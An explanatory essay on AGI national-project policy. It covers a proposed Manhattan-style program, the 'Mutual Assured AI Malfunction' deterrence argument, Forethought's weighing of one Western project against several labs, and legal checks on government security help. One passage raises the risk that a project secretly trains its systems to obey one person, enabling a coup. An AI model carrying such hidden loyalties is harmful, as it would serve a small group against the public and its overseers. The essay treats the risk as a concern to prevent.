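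In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, but the commission's definition was more demanding. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies its highest priority rating. Despite its name, the program would resemble ordinary defense contracting, because several companies could take part and any of them could decline.

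Gladstone AI's 2025 report, which claimed that spies had penetrated the labs, paid more attention to what a project would need to stay secure. It favored building data centers that were secure from the start over repairing the labs' existing ones. It also discussed how to stop the people in charge from misusing the finished system, which better security against outsiders would not prevent.

In the more centralized versions, a company can refuse to join, but it has little say once it has joined. Its weights, chips and best researchers would be at a site that the government guards. Researchers could still resign, which would give them leverage for as long as the project needed them. The president would have the final word on training and use, and Congress could cut the budget if it learned enough about the project to object.

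Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued against a national project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They thought China wouldn't wait while the United States built a system that could dominate it. China could steal the model, sabotage the training through hackers or insiders or, in the worst case, attack the data centers. The data centers and their power supply would be too large to hide from satellites.

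*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which neither the US nor China could safely try for a monopoly on superintelligence, because the other could wreck the attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper proposes preserving this deterrent while keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists. Under this proposal, government security help would have a narrower purpose than winning a race.

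Much of this argument also applies to private labs, since China cares more about what an American system can do than about who owns it. But a national project would make it harder for Beijing to believe that the system was an ordinary commercial product. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. That may be difficult if the next big advance is a better algorithm, because satellites cannot detect it.

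### One project or several

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They begin with security, arguing that one project would have fewer systems and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could spend more on protecting each of them than any single company could, and would have access to the government's best protection.

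A single project would also be a more tempting target, so a rival would attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defenses were ready. If it grew larger than the separate labs combined, it could also have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit. Forethought concludes that merging the labs would do more to keep out weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a single project and a strong motive to do so.

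The effect of a merger on the race is also uncertain. American labs would no longer compete with each other, and pooling their chips could lengthen the country's lead, leaving more time to be careful later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to use their lead for a pause.

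The argument about power is stronger. Competing companies have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to those models. The companies' experts can also spot wrongdoing at a rival and have a reason to expose it. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained those systems to obey one person. It would also work closely with the president, who can give one project more attention than each of five. The United States would have fewer independent centers of power, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control.

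A government could give the project a charter requiring it to sell access to its models and submit to outside checks. Forethought doubts that this would work as well as competition, because a lab that stops selling good models loses its customers, while the project could ignore its charter without consequence unless someone powerful enforced it. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the labs would be bad on balance, though they stress that they are very unsure.

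One reply to the concern that a single project would attract more spies is that several labs are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose that each of three labs has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights in a year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses them is about 49 percent. Merging the labs would make a theft more likely only if stronger attacks raised the single project's risk from 20 percent to more than 49 percent. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a merged project could attract more spies and still lower the overall risk of theft.

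The lab with the weakest security may not have the best model, however, so losing its weights could do less damage than losing a national project's. The government could also protect all the labs or make them meet a high standard, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't secure several. But outside estimates in 2026 still put the labs at about SL3, and the NSA's help doesn't yet amount to a common standard.

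Another reply is that private labs may not be very independent of the state or good at checking each other. If Reuters' sources are right, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their encryption research at the NSA's request. If one agency provides security help to all three, they could remain separate companies while the same officials gain influence over each. That supports the concern about concentrated power, but it also makes the existing arrangement look more like a national project. Aschenbrenner's supporters can add that voters choose a president but not a lab's chief executive.

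Forethought rejects two arguments that a merger is inevitable, one based on the high cost of training and the other on the leading lab pulling too far ahead for anyone to compete. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, the revenue can support two projects. The government could also make the leader sell older models to its rivals, for example by requiring it to share the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the lead, but the buyers would need security as good as the seller's.

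The choice between a single national project and several labs also depends on which disaster seems more likely. Hadshar and Davidson think there is a less than 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI that its makers can't control. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent might accept more concentrated power to end the race between American labs. Someone who worries most about a coup should prefer several labs, even if spies occasionally get into one.

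Some designs fall between conditional support and a single national project. A central project could train the base model and test it for safety, then let several companies adapt and sell a version close to the best. The state would guard the most valuable weights, and the companies would keep some independent expertise and income. Alternatively, the labs could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Amodei's veto is similar, so his plan would provide some of a national project's control over racing without merging the labs.

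### Keeping help from becoming control

A lab has less reason to fear security help if officials can't withdraw it as a punishment. The simplest way to ensure this is to offer help to every frontier lab on the same terms. A president angry with one company could then cancel its contracts but would have to keep warning it about Chinese hackers. Equal terms also make it harder for a favored lab to use government protection as an advantage over its rivals. They don't entirely prevent regulatory capture, because the largest labs could ask for security requirements that smaller ones can't afford.

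The June order gives "trusted partners" early access to frontier models, but there are no established criteria for who qualifies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One of the fellows' proposals would have NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. A company that met the criteria but was turned down could then demand an explanation from officials.

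Published conditions would limit both the state and the companies it favors. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it's unclear which models the unpublished testing framework covers and whether it lets a lab share those models with foreign governments. Officials could answer both questions without revealing anything about the tests.

Courts can overrule officials, but they often defer to them on national security. In 2007 Yahoo refused a secret order to help with surveillance. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and a secret court ruled against the company the next year. The public didn't get the details until 2014. The case shows that a company can contest a classified demand without revealing it, but that doing so can be isolating and expensive. A court for AI disputes would need judges with access to independent technical experts, and would have to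 rule within weeks, because a model can become outdated during a normal lawsuit.

Reports to Congress would help most with requests that never reach a court. A law could require agencies to list each request that a lab delay a model or stop a line of research, along with what the lab received and whether it agreed. The list would also show which companies were getting unusually good treatment. Its value would depend on whether the members of Congress who read it could consult outside experts.

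End dates force officials to justify a power again. The law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies expires unless Congress renews it. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and changed some of the rules the last two times. End dates are therefore more likely to lead to amendments than to end a program.

They can also remove protections that companies rely on. A 2015 law encouraged firms to share information about cyberattacks and restricted the government's use of that information to regulate them. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. For AI labs, it would be safer for the government's power to give orders to expire early and its promise of help to expire later. A lab would then have time to replace the government's services before losing them.

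Labs would be more willing to admit their weaknesses if the agency that helps them were separate from the one that punishes them. American aviation works this way to some extent. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. A lab could likewise show its worst security holes to a team barred from telling the officials who negotiate contracts or decide on releases. The hard part would be designing an exception for real emergencies, since a team that found Chinese hackers copying a lab's newest weights would have to report it.
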